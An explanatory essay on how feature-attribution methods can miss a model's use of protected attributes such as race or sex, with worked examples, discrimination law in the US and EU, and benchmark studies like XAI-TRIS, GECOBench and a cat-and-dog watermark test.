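The neighborhood now acts as a proxy for race. With r = 0.8 and both variables on the same scale, the average gap between racial groups is 0.8² = 64 per cent of what it was when the clerks discriminated openly. American banks once did something similar deliberately, refusing loans in areas where Black people lived, a practice known as redlining. The lender in the example can do it unintentionally, just by following the common advice to leave race out.

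To remedy this, the economists Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed fitting the model with the protected attribute included, so that the other features are weighted only for their own predictive value, and then giving everyone the same average value for the attribute when making predictions. In the loan example, the result is base − x1, and the neighborhood's weight stays at zero. When they tried this on a system that identifies unemployed workers at risk of using up their benefits, it reduced accuracy only slightly. Grabowicz and colleagues, drawing on the literature on attributions, similarly aim to remove the influence of the protected attribute and preserve the influence of everything else. They also cite a warning that methods that force equal outcomes without using the attribute in decisions can penalize women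 who have short hair or can program, because those features are associated with men.

In the hiring example with biased records, setting everyone's G to its average of one half gives T − 5 and equal pass rates. With a biased test, the same remedy turns the full model, T + 10G, into T + 5, which leaves the groups 10 points apart, compared with 8 if G is deleted. The gap is wider because the model keeps its full weight on the biased test but loses the correction that G provided. Grabowicz and colleagues' method assumes that the features and the protected attribute are causes of the decision or outcome. They warn that a collider among the features, such as the biased test, will make the fitted model respond to an attribute that has no influence on the outcome. An organization therefore has to know where the bias lies before it can choose a remedy, and it cannot learn this from a score for G.

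Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue against blinding models at all. They used data on American students to predict success at college, with and without race among the inputs, and simulated admissions. Including race produced a better-performing class for a given number of Black students admitted, and more Black students admitted for a given level of class performance. The blind model misranked Black applicants against one another, because the same grades and test scores predict somewhat different results depending on race. They conclude that a preference for fairness should affect how a college uses the predictions, for instance by setting different cutoffs, but not how it makes them.

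The argument is persuasive when the target is sound, and college grades may be close enough. But when supervisors have marked down group 1, a model with G predicts their records best by marking group 1 down too. An employer who accepted the general rule would then keep G, the one input that lets the model do this. U.S. law also bars employers from using different cutoffs by race.

### The race term in the kidney equation

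Medicine has had this dispute over how to estimate patients' kidney function. Kidneys filter creatinine, a waste product of muscle, out of the blood, and doctors estimate how well they filter from the creatinine that remains. In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration published an equation, CKD-EPI, that used creatinine, age, sex and race, and multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the data behind the equation, Black participants had on average more creatinine in their blood than others with the same measured filtration rate, so without the factor the equation would have underestimated their kidney function.

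This has the same structure as Wilming and colleagues' example of a blood marker whose normal level differs between groups. The entry for race had a large direct effect. A creatinine level that gave a filtration rate of 18 for a White patient gave 20.9 for a Black patient of the same age and sex. In the United States, patients can begin to build up waiting time for a transplant when the rate is 20 or lower, so the entry for race could determine whether a patient qualified.

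Whether the correction was the right size is a separate question, which Inker and colleagues (2021) tested in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* by comparing estimates with direct measurements of filtration. The 2009 equation overestimated filtration by a median of 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 in others. Leaving out the race factor underestimated it by 7.1 units in Black patients. An equation refitted without race underestimated it by 3.6 units in Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 in everyone else.

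Thus the errors for the two groups differed by 3.2 units under the old equation and by 7.5 under the new one. Removing race made accuracy less equal across the groups, as it did with the biased test. American kidney specialists nevertheless adopted the new equation in 2021, and since January 2023 the national transplant network has required hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients lost because of the old calculation.

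They had reasons that are absent from the hiring example. Errors of the same size are not equally harmful, because an estimate that is too high delays treatment, while one that is too low mostly leads to extra checks. Race itself does not raise creatinine. It stands in for unknown differences in muscle, diet or metabolism, which vary widely among people recorded as Black, so a factor that is right on average can be wrong for most individuals. Race is also not a clean suppressor here, because kidney failure is considerably more common among Black Americans. Yet the 2021 equation still has terms for sex, which also stands in for muscle mass, and the arguments about averages and individuals apply there too. Race and sex seem to be treated differently because of how people regard the two categories, which an attribution score could not have shown.

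Inker and colleagues also tested equations that leave out race and combine creatinine with cystatin C, a protein whose level depends less on muscle. These were more accurate than the new creatinine equation and had smaller differences between the groups. Similarly, if the employer used a test without the penalty, G would not be needed to correct the scores.

### Adjusted scores on employment tests

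Congress prohibited race-norming, a practice close to the biased-test model. In 1981 the US Employment Service, which refers job seekers to employers, began converting scores on its general aptitude test into percentiles within the applicant's own group, which was Black, Hispanic or everyone else. An employer who saw that a candidate was at the 80th percentile would not know that the raw score needed to reach that percentile depended on race. After the Justice Department objected, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences studied the practice and in 1989 recommended continuing a form of it.

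The committee was concerned that the test predicted job performance only modestly. Group differences in scores were therefore much larger than group differences in performance, and capable people from the lower-scoring group failed more often. The committee did not argue that the test deducted points from Black applicants who could do the job equally well. It found that a single prediction formula, if anything, slightly overpredicted their performance. Race-norming was thus a remedy for a weak test, whereas the model T + 10G corrects a biased one. Percentiles within groups happen to give the right answer for the biased test, since they rank people by ability there. But they also equalize pass rates when the test is fair and the groups differ in ability.

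The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores, set different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies whatever the employer's reason. An employer who could prove that a test understated one group's ability by exactly 10 points could drop or repair the test, but could not add the points back.

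Courts have been more flexible about sex. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14, and a man who managed 29 sued. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016) a federal appeals court held that different numbers can amount to one standard if they demand the same level of fitness from both sexes. T + 10G rests on the same reasoning, with fitness as the target and push-ups as the biased test. The court tied its reasoning to physiological differences between men and women, so we can't assume another court would extend it to race or to a written examination.

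### "Use" in American and European law

American employment law separates two readings of "use". One is disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, "because of" means but-for cause, something without which the decision would have been different. The Supreme Court described the method in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020): "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". This method looks for the attribute's direct effect and is nearly the same as the paired test.

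Accurate statistics do not make it lawful to use a protected attribute. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer had charged women more than men for the same monthly pension because women as a group live longer. The statistics were correct, but the Supreme Court held the charge unlawful because many individual women do not live longer than men. On this reading, the model that ignores G passes, but the model that corrects a biased test uses G just as much as the model that copies biased supervisors. The ban on adjusted scores makes the correcting model's legal position worse.

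Disparate impact, the other heading, covers practices that are neutral on their face but fall more heavily on one group. The Supreme Court introduced it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required a high-school education or an intelligence test for jobs, though neither was significantly related to the work. The usual measure is the ratio of the groups' pass rates. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) traces the customary threshold of four-fifths to a California commission in 1971. In the hiring example, the ratio is 31/69 = 0.45 whenever the employer uses the biased test without G. That is below the threshold, so the employer would have to justify using the test.

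Since 1991, a statute has set the order in which the two sides make their case. The complainant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that has less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt. A fairer test is such an alternative when only the test is biased. But if the performance records share the bias, the test predicts recorded performance perfectly, so the employer's evidence is nearly impossible to rebut unless the complainant challenges the records themselves.

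The federal government has largely abandoned this second reading. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give such cases low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion addressed to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII. According to the Justice Department, the opinion helps implement that order. It concludes that the commission's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone. Under its interpretation, unequal effects serve only to detect hidden intent, aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The opinion also cites a December 2025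 rule that rescinded parts of the department's regulations under Title VI, the part of the Act that covers organizations receiving federal money. The department rescinded them on the ground that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination.

The opinion's account of incentives may matter most to someone auditing a model. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the threat of liability pushes employers into decisions based on race, and that even a neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which New Haven lost after throwing out a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done better on it. On this view, an employer who found a 10-point gap and refitted the model to close it could create the liability that the audit was meant to prevent. The employer would face less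 legal risk if it replaced the test because it measured reading when the job needed none.

The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that it neither amends Title VII nor ends private claims or claims under state law. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the old question of whether a screening device measures what the job requires applies as much to a machine that scores résumés as to a written test. But under its present chair, the commission has sent a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. As of December 2026, the statute still contains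 both readings, but federal agencies pursue only the first.

European Union law also prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination, and neither depends on intent. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favorably than another in a comparable situation on grounds such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral criterion that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers set different premiums for men and women based on accurate statistics. A defender of the corrected test could argue that applicants of equal ability are the ones in a "comparable situation", but the ruling gives little support to arguments of that kind.

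The EU's AI Act adds duties without redefining discrimination. It classes recruitment software as high-risk, and Haufe and colleagues quote its requirement that people who deploy such systems be able to interpret the output. That requirement does not prescribe an attribution method. Most of these duties were originally due to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, so an employer's deadline depends on that amendment. The Act also lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, under safeguards, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In the hiring example, they can therefore leave G out of the model but keep it for the audit, where it is needed to calculate pass rates by group.

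## How attributions miss a feature that the model uses

Most attribution methods give a score of zero, or close to it, to some features that a model's decisions depend on. So if a company accused of discrimination defends itself with an attribution that gives race or sex a score of zero, its model may still use that feature. Different methods miss different features, and what an auditor can conclude from a zero therefore depends on the method.

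### Suppressors

Methods with the statistical association property give a suppressor an attribution of zero even when it determines the result in many individual cases. In the blood-marker model, the pattern for sex is zero, yet the entry for sex determines the result for every patient with a reading between 12.5 and 16.5. Under the distributions assumed earlier, this range includes 67 per cent of sick women and healthy men, and about a tenth of everyone else.

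If a clerk records a sick woman as male, the chance that the model misses her illness rises from 11 to 77 per cent. A hospital that trusted the attribution of zero would see no reason to check the sex column for such errors.

### Effects that cancel

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) gives an example of unequal pay at a startup. Women there do better work than men, and salary depends on performance, but the executive who sets salaries also favors men. Let M be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let the favoritism be worth 10 units:

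```
performance = −10·M + ability
salary      = performance + 10·M = ability
```

The direct effect of being male on salary is +10 and the effect through performance is −10, so men and women earn the same on average. For a model that reproduces these salaries, the pattern gives M a score of zero even though the model uses M. Marginal SHAP gives M +5 for men and −5 for women.

The equations are the same as in the biased hiring test, but here the performance records are accurate, so the 10 points are a bonus for being male. As in the hiring example, no attribution shows whether the points are a correction or a bonus.

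At the startup, each employee would also have earned the same salary if they had been of the other sex, but an auditor could not establish that from the data. *Causal Fairness Analysis* constructs a second version of the example, with the same causal diagram and data distribution, in which a change of sex would raise some salaries and lower others. The average effect is zero in both versions.

Effects can also cancel when the model does not receive the attribute. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) consider a model that adds two features. In one group the first feature averages 2 and the second −2, and in the other group the averages are reversed. The outputs have the same distribution in both groups, but marginal SHAP values for the first feature, measured relative to the average over everyone, average +2 in one group and −2 in the other. Mougan and colleagues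 propose training a classifier to predict people's group from the SHAP values of the features other than the attribute. If the classifier beats chance, they conclude that the model treats the groups unequally.

Their test catches cancellation that a comparison of outcomes would miss. However, it would also flag the hiring model that corrects for a biased test, because that test's SHAP values are 10 points lower in one group. A positive result is therefore a reason to investigate further, but is not enough to establish unfairness.

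### Interactions

Let x1 and x2 be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let y = x1·x2. Whether x1 is 1 or −1, y is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so x1 alone is not associated with y. The same is true of x2. A model that multiplies the two features predicts y perfectly, but the pattern gives both features an attribution of zero, as the statistical association property requires. An auditor who relied on the pattern would wrongly conclude that neither feature is important to the model.

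Shapley values do better here, because they also consider what x1 adds once x2 is known. When both features are 1,

```
score of x1 = ½(E[y | x1] − E[y]) + ½(E[y | x1, x2] − E[y | x2])
            = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5
```

When the product is −1, the score is −0.5. The average score over all cases is therefore zero again, unless the audit takes absolute values first.

Martin and Haufe also use a product of two features to argue that scoring features one at a time is not enough. This is a notable concession, because Haufe helped to propose the statistical association property. They code the features as 0 and 1, but this leaves x1 associated with y, which averages 0.5 when x1 is 1 and 0 when x1 is 0. Even with the coding used here, the association disappears only if the cases balance exactly. If x2 is 1 in 60 per cent of cases, x1 has a correlation of 0.2 with y. Real interactions will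 probably produce some association of this kind, but it can be small compared with the feature's role in the model.

The same effect can hide discrimination. Suppose a firm promotes the day-shift workers in group 0 and the night-shift workers in group 1, and half of each group works nights. The firm promotes half of each group, yet group membership affects every decision. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) uses the term "masked disparity" for the part of an attribute's influence that does not show in the outcomes. Here it is one bit, the maximum for two groups of equal size, because the promotion decision alone gives no information about a worker's group but determines it when combined with the shift. Comparing the groups' promotion rates within each shift would expose the rule.

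### Credit shared among copies

Conditional SHAP divides credit equally among identical features, even if the model reads only one of them, as Mohseni and colleagues proved for their malware detectors. Suppose a model reads only G, which has an effect of 10 points, and the data contain four exact copies of G under other names. Then G gets 2 points of credit, and the four copies, which the model never reads, get the other 8.

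Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, work out what one copy does when the model also uses another feature, A. Extending their formula to m identical columns, including the original B, gives

```
score of B = (what B adds alone) / (m + 1)
           + (what B adds after A) / (m(m + 1))
```

The second term shrinks much faster as m grows, and a suppressor has only this term, because it adds nothing on its own. In the Gaussian example of Wilming and colleagues, x2 had a conditional SHAP score of −0.14. With four copies of x2 in the data, its weight in the formula falls from 1/2 to 1/30 and its score to −0.009, although the model has not changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that if an innocuous feature perfectly matches a sensitive one, a fairness audit that lists both will give different numbers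 from an audit that lists only one.

Marginal SHAP ignores copies of a feature that the model does not use, but training may spread the weight over several copies. If five identical columns each have a weight of 2, instead of one column having a weight of 10, editing any single column moves the output only a fifth as much. A paired test that edits one column has the same weakness. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, trained a perfectly accurate classifier on data in which three features encoded the same number. Scrambling any one of the three left accuracy at 87 or 88 per cent. When they removed the shared information from all the features, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

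Dropping a feature and refitting the model can completely miss the model's use of that feature. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) gives a case of two dependent features in which leave-one-covariate-out assigns zero importance to both, whatever their weights in the model, because each can replace the other. An auditor who drops sex, refits the model and finds the same accuracy has learnt only that the other columns can predict the outcome equally well without it.

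### Attributes that the model never receives

A model that never receives race has no attribution score for race, though its other features may act as proxies. Adler and colleagues call the effect of such proxies indirect influence. They alter each of the other features until it no longer reveals race, run the original model on the altered data, and measure the loss of accuracy. For example, with two racial groups, they replace each person's income with the midpoint of the two groups' incomes at that person's percentile within their own group. If the 30th percentile is $20,000 in one group and $30,000 in the other, people at that percentile in both groups get $25,000.

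Adler and colleagues also trained a decision tree on the data with three equivalent features, and the tree used only one of them. Scrambling either of the other two had no effect, but removing the information they contained reduced accuracy from 100 to 53 per cent. They then audited a tree that predicted income from census data. Scrambling only the column for race or sex changed almost none of its predictions. Removing the information about race from all features changed 8 per cent of the predictions, and removing the information about sex changed 13 per cent.

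This method alters features one at a time, so a combination of them may still reveal race, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge. A large indirect influence also does not show why a feature matters. For example, income may differ between racial groups and still be in the model because it predicts repayment.

Auditors often have only a file of past scores and cannot run the model. For such cases, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, train one transparent model to imitate the scores and another to predict the actual outcomes, then compare the two. They give both models race and sex, even if the original did not use them. They tested this on a Chicago Police Department score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The department had released 16 features and said that the score used eight of them. The model trained to imitate the score gave importance to those eight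 and none to the rest, which included race and sex.

Tan and colleagues suggest that a flat result for race also indicates whether the original model is biased through other features. This does not follow if the auditor's file includes the proxy for race. In the loan example of Grabowicz and colleagues, the charge under the model fitted without race is base − x1 − 0.8·x2, where x2 is the neighborhood and has a correlation of 0.8 with race. An imitation fitted with x1, neighborhood and race reproduces this formula and gives race a weight of zero. If the file lacks the neighborhood, the imitation gives race a weight of −0.8 × 0.8 = −0.64, even though the lender's model and the gap between racial groups are the same.

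A missing column may also have affected Tan and colleagues' audit of COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The model they trained to imitate COMPAS gave African Americans higher risk scores than the recorded outcomes warranted. But their test suggested that their data lacked features that COMPAS used, so race may partly have been a proxy for them.

More recent work concentrates on finding the proxies. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, argues that overall measures such as correlation can miss a value that identifies only a few people. Suppose half of all applicants are women, and 2 per cent of the women but none of the men attended a women's college. Attendance has a correlation of only 0.10 with sex, yet it identifies everyone who lists it as a woman. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, therefore judges a feature by its most revealing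 value or range of values, and flags it if

```
P(group | value) ≥ B·π / (1 − π + B·π)
```

Here π is the group's share of all applicants and B is the strength of evidence the auditor requires. With B = 19, the threshold is 95 per cent for a group that makes up half of the applicants and 37 per cent for one that makes up 3 per cent. A single threshold of 95 per cent would require evidence about 32 times as strong for the smaller group as for the larger one. The test does not involve the lender's model, so it can show that a feature could reveal group membership but not that the model uses it that way. It also examines one feature at a time, so it can miss proxies that work only in combination.

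Any search for proxies needs some information about the protected attribute. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves that, under its own definition of a proxy, none exists if the auditor's background knowledge does not mention the attribute. Lenders often do not record race, so auditors estimate it from surnames and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that such estimates can hide real disparities or create spurious ones. If two groups are equally large and the estimates are right 80 per cent of the time in each, a true gap of 10 points will be measured as 6, even when the errors are random.

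### What a zero score means

Part of the confusion arises because "unimportant" can mean two things. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes a feature that is independent of the target from one that adds no information about the target once all other features are known. Suppressors and the two factors in y = x1·x2 are independent of the target, but each adds information about it once the other features are known. An exact copy of a predictive feature is not independent of the target, but it adds no information once the original is known.

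Mougan and colleagues prove that if the model is linear and all the features are independent of one another, zero Shapley values for a protected attribute guarantee that the output is independent of that attribute. The guarantee fails when the features are not independent. In their counterexample, x1 is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, the model's output is x1, and the protected attribute is x1², so it is 1 or 4. Marginal SHAP gives the attribute zero because the model does not use it. Conditional SHAP also gives it zero, because x1 is equally likely to be positive or negative at either value of the attribute, so the expected output stays at zero. The pattern is also zero. Yet the output depends on the attribute, since a cutoff of 1.5 accepts half of the people whose attribute is 4 and nobody whose attribute is 1.

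A nonlinear model can use a feature even when the feature's attribution is zero, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues pointed out. A feature with zero attribution can also be related to the outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) gives a worked example in which permutation importance missed a relevant feature, presumably because the model relied mostly on another one.

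| Source of the zero | What an auditor can say | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | The feature has no linear correlation with the output | The model uses it as a suppressor or in an interaction |
| Marginal SHAP, in every case | If the model is linear, it ignores this entry | Proxies have the same effect; a nonlinear model may still use the entry |
| Conditional SHAP, in one case | The feature's contributions average to zero over the orders | The model uses the feature, and its contributions cancel |
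| Permutation importance | Shuffling this column does not change average accuracy | Individual decisions change, or copies of the feature make up for it |
| Refitting without the feature | Other columns can replace it | The current model relies on it heavily |
| Paired test | Editing this entry changed none of the tested decisions | Proxies affect decisions, or untested cases would change |
| No score, because the attribute is not an input | The model does not receive the attribute | Other features reveal it |

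## What tests with known answers show

The examples so far have few enough features to work out by hand. Images and texts have thousands, and nobody can say in advance which ones a neural network should use. Researchers have therefore built datasets in which they decide which pixels or words contain information about the target, then checked which ones attribution methods pick out. Most of the tests described here that include suppressors come from Stefan Haufe's group in Berlin, which judges attribution scores by the statistical association property.

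### A planted distractor

Wilming and colleagues ran such a test in the paper that introduced the blood-marker example. Each image has 8 by 8 pixels and is a sum of three parts:

```
image = λ1 · signal · y  +  λ2 · distractor · ρ  +  λ3 · noise
```

Here y is the class, 1 or −1, and ρ is a random number unrelated to the class. The signal appears in the upper left and lower left corners. The distractor appears in the upper left, where it overlaps the signal, and in the upper right, where there is no signal. The upper right is therefore a suppressor, like the heartbeat channel in the brain-imaging example.

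One study generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and fitted linear classifiers. It measured how often a random pixel with signal got a higher absolute score than a random pixel without signal. At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost always right, yet LIME and permutation importance reached only about 0.6 on this measure, where guessing gives 0.5. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations did moderately well. Permutation importance and LRP gave the lower left corner, which has signal and no distractor, much less importance than the upper right.

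The pattern and a few related methods scored almost perfectly, largely because of how the test was designed. In these images, a pixel's covariance with the class is proportional to the signal at that pixel, which also defines the right answer. The pattern estimates the same covariance from the classifier's output, so it can hardly fail when the classifier is nearly perfect. The other methods' failures are more informative. The measure is a little unfair to them, since a classifier may not need every signal pixel and a method loses points for omitting an unused one. But the methods ranked similarly on a second measure that mostly overlooks such omissions.

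### Shapes on blurred backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to problems that a linear model cannot solve. Their images have 64 by 64 pixels and contain T-shaped and L-shaped blocks like those in the game Tetris. There are four tasks:

- Linear: one class has a T near the top left, the other an L near the bottom right.
- Multiplicative: the shapes are in the same places, but they weaken the background noise beneath them instead of adding brightness.
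- Moving: the T or L can be anywhere and in any of four orientations.
- XOR: every image has both shapes, each either lighter or darker than the background. In one class the two shapes match, and in the other they differ.

The background is independent noise, blurred noise or a photograph. Blurring makes neighboring pixels vary together, so the pixels around a shape become suppressors for the noise under it.

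The researchers tested 16 attribution methods on up to three kinds of classifier. They compared the methods with four baselines that ignore the classifier: two edge-detection filters, random numbers and the image itself. Methods usually did worse on blurred backgrounds than on independent noise, and importance outside the shapes increased most clearly in the moving task. In the moving and XOR tasks with blurred backgrounds, an edge filter that only compares each pixel with its four neighbors outperformed nearly all the attribution methods. It probably did well because only the shapes were sharp in these images.

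Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes until the classifiers were accurate enough, so their evidence doesn't fully isolate the effect of suppressors. The shapes had a weight of 0.64 with independent noise and 0.04 with blurred noise in the multiplicative task, 0.575 and 0.375 in the moving task, and 0.03 and 0.02 in the linear task. Only the XOR task used the same weight for both. In the other three tasks, blurred noise came with a weaker signal as well as with suppressors, and either could have increased the importance assigned to the background.

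In the XOR task, a pixel in the T is lighter in half of the images of each class and darker in the other half, so by itself it is unrelated to the class, like x1 in the earlier example y = x1·x2. Clark and colleagues count it as informative, which conflicts with the definition based on statistical association, although they state that the two agree. A method that satisfied the statistical association property would give every pixel in these images a score of zero. Counting the shapes as the right answer is reasonable, since nothing else distinguishes the classes. But if a pixel can count because it is informative together with others, excluding suppressors requires a further reason, since they are informative in the same way.

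### Sentences in three genders

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Dox and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to text. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote each one in a female, a male and a non-binary form, which a classifier has to tell apart. Every sentence appears in all three forms, so only the altered words are associated with the target. A word like "kitchen" is equally common in each class, even if it is strongly associated with women in older novels.

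The dataset has two versions. In one, the researchers altered only the words that refer to the subject, so "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt". In the other, they altered all gendered words, so the aunt also becomes an uncle. They scored each explanation by the share of its total importance that fell on altered words. If two altered words together got 0.9 of the total, the explanation scored 0.9, even if one of them got nothing.

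For most methods, this share stayed below 0.25 when only the subject's words had changed and was often above 0.25 when all gendered words had. Part of that difference comes from the number of changed words. A method that gave all seven words of the example equal importance would score 2/7 (0.29) in the first version and 3/7 (0.43) in the second. The first version is also a harder task, because the classifier must identify which person is the subject. Neighboring words can help with that without being associated with the target, so it is debatable whether giving them importance is a mistake.

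The classifiers were versions of BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. The researchers wanted to know whether gender stereotypes from that text affect explanations, and whether further training removes them. They compared four training regimes, which changed different parts of BERT: its embeddings (the vectors that represent individual words), the attention layers that combine information from different words, and a final classification layer.

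| What the researchers trained | Accuracy, all gendered words altered | Accuracy, subject's words altered |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| Final layer, and new embeddings from scratch | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Final layer, and the existing embeddings | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| Final layer, existing embeddings and attention layers | 99.7% | 98.8% |

When all gendered words were altered, the four regimes were about equally accurate, but the two in the middle rows put more importance on the right words. The researchers conclude that BERT's embeddings contain gender bias that affects explanations. This fits the poor result for training the final layer alone, but it does not explain why the regime in the last row did worse than the one above it, since that regime also retrained the embeddings.

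The best explanations came from a much smaller network trained only on these sentences. The researchers take this as further evidence, since the network could not have learned stereotypes from other text. But it is also far simpler than BERT, which may be enough to explain the result. The researchers acknowledge that a developer who sees importance assigned to a word like "kitchen" cannot tell whether the model is flawed or the score is an artifact.

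No method was best in every test. Integrated gradients did best on BERT, where LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP were also among the top methods. But LIME was one of the worst methods on the 8-by-8 images, and it often produced meaningless maps in XAI-TRIS.

### Cats, dogs and a watermark

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to examine a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. The resulting map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than in the other. The finding became a famous example of attribution exposing a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but fails elsewhere. But nobody had checked whether LRP would also have highlighted the watermark if the classifier had not used it.

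Haufe's group ran this check in *Feature salience*, using 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three training sets, adding a translucent white logo as a watermark near the top of some pictures. In the class-linked set, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced set, half of each did, so the watermark gave no information about the class but could act as a suppressor. The third set had no watermarks. For each set, they trained 25 networks, five on each of five random splits of the data.

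The next table gives the networks' accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a network correctly ranks a random picture of one animal against a random picture of the other.

| Watermark in training | Tested on class-linked pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

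The networks in the first row learnt the shortcut. Their accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stops being informative, while the balanced networks' accuracy stays the same. An attribution method that reveals what a network has learnt should assign the watermark very different importance in these two rows.

The researchers gave all the networks the same test pictures, with and without the watermark, and applied five methods. For each importance map, they divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture, ignoring signs. A value of 2 means pixels in that area got twice the average importance. These are the mean values for cats, and those for dogs were slightly lower.

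| Method | Class-linked | Balanced | Absent | Same area without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06 to 1.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.03 to 1.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.03 to 1.16 |
| LRP, ε variant | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.08 to 1.19 |
| LRP, αβ variant | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.99 to 1.13 |
| Edge filter (ignores the network) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.07 |

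Every method gives the watermark extra importance in all three cases, and that importance is highest for the networks that had never seen a watermark. If the methods responded mainly to information about the class, the first column would be far above the others. The values in the last column are close to 1 for the class-linked networks, but they would also be high if the methods responded mainly to class information, because a missing watermark at a fixed position suggests a cat just as its presence suggests a dog. The researchers conclude that the methods respond mostly to salience, or how much part of the picture stands out.

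Across all three kinds of network, the watermark's visibility explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variance in the measure, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been class-linked or balanced in training explained only 2 or 3 per cent. Including the networks trained without watermarks raises the figure for training to between 8 and 31 per cent, mostly because the watermark, which was new to those networks, scored even higher in importance.

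The 2 or 3 per cent understates how much the shortcut matters, because it comes from pooling pictures with and without the watermark, and the difference between those two groups accounts for most of the total variance. The published means and standard errors imply that, among watermarked cats, the difference between class-linked and balanced training explains about 11 per cent of the variance for integrated gradients and 19 per cent for the αβ variant of LRP. With the best cut-off on this measure, someone guessing which kind of network produced a map would be right about 64 per cent of the time for integrated gradients and 69 per cent for LRP. These rates are optimistic because the figures are averages over five networks. The maps therefore contain some evidence of the shortcut, but an auditor with one network and nothing to compare it with could not use it.

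### Brightness and the choice of baseline

To find out why the watermark stood out, the researchers reversed the encoding of brightness, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same. But gradient SHAP and the ε variant of LRP now assigned the watermarked area less importance with the watermark present than with it absent. Integrated gradients did too, except in networks trained without watermarks. Deconvolution and the αβ variant of LRP still assigned the area more importance when the watermark was present.

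A linear model shows how this can happen. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives a pixel with brightness 0.9 and weight w a score of 0.9w. After the brightness is reversed, the pixel's value is 0.1 and an equivalent model has weight −w, so the score is −0.1w. The pixel affects the decision as before, but its score is one-ninth as large in magnitude. Part of what the researchers call salience therefore comes from using a black image as the baseline.

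A defender of the functional view could fairly object to the zero baseline and to ignoring signs. If a balanced network subtracts the watermark, some of the watermark's pixels will raise the output and others will lower it. These contributions may largely cancel, but their absolute values all add to the importance. For someone looking for a shortcut, a better baseline would be the same picture without the watermark, because the scores from integrated gradients would then add up to the change in output that the watermark causes. Running the network on both pictures would give that number more easily, but either method requires suspecting the watermark first.

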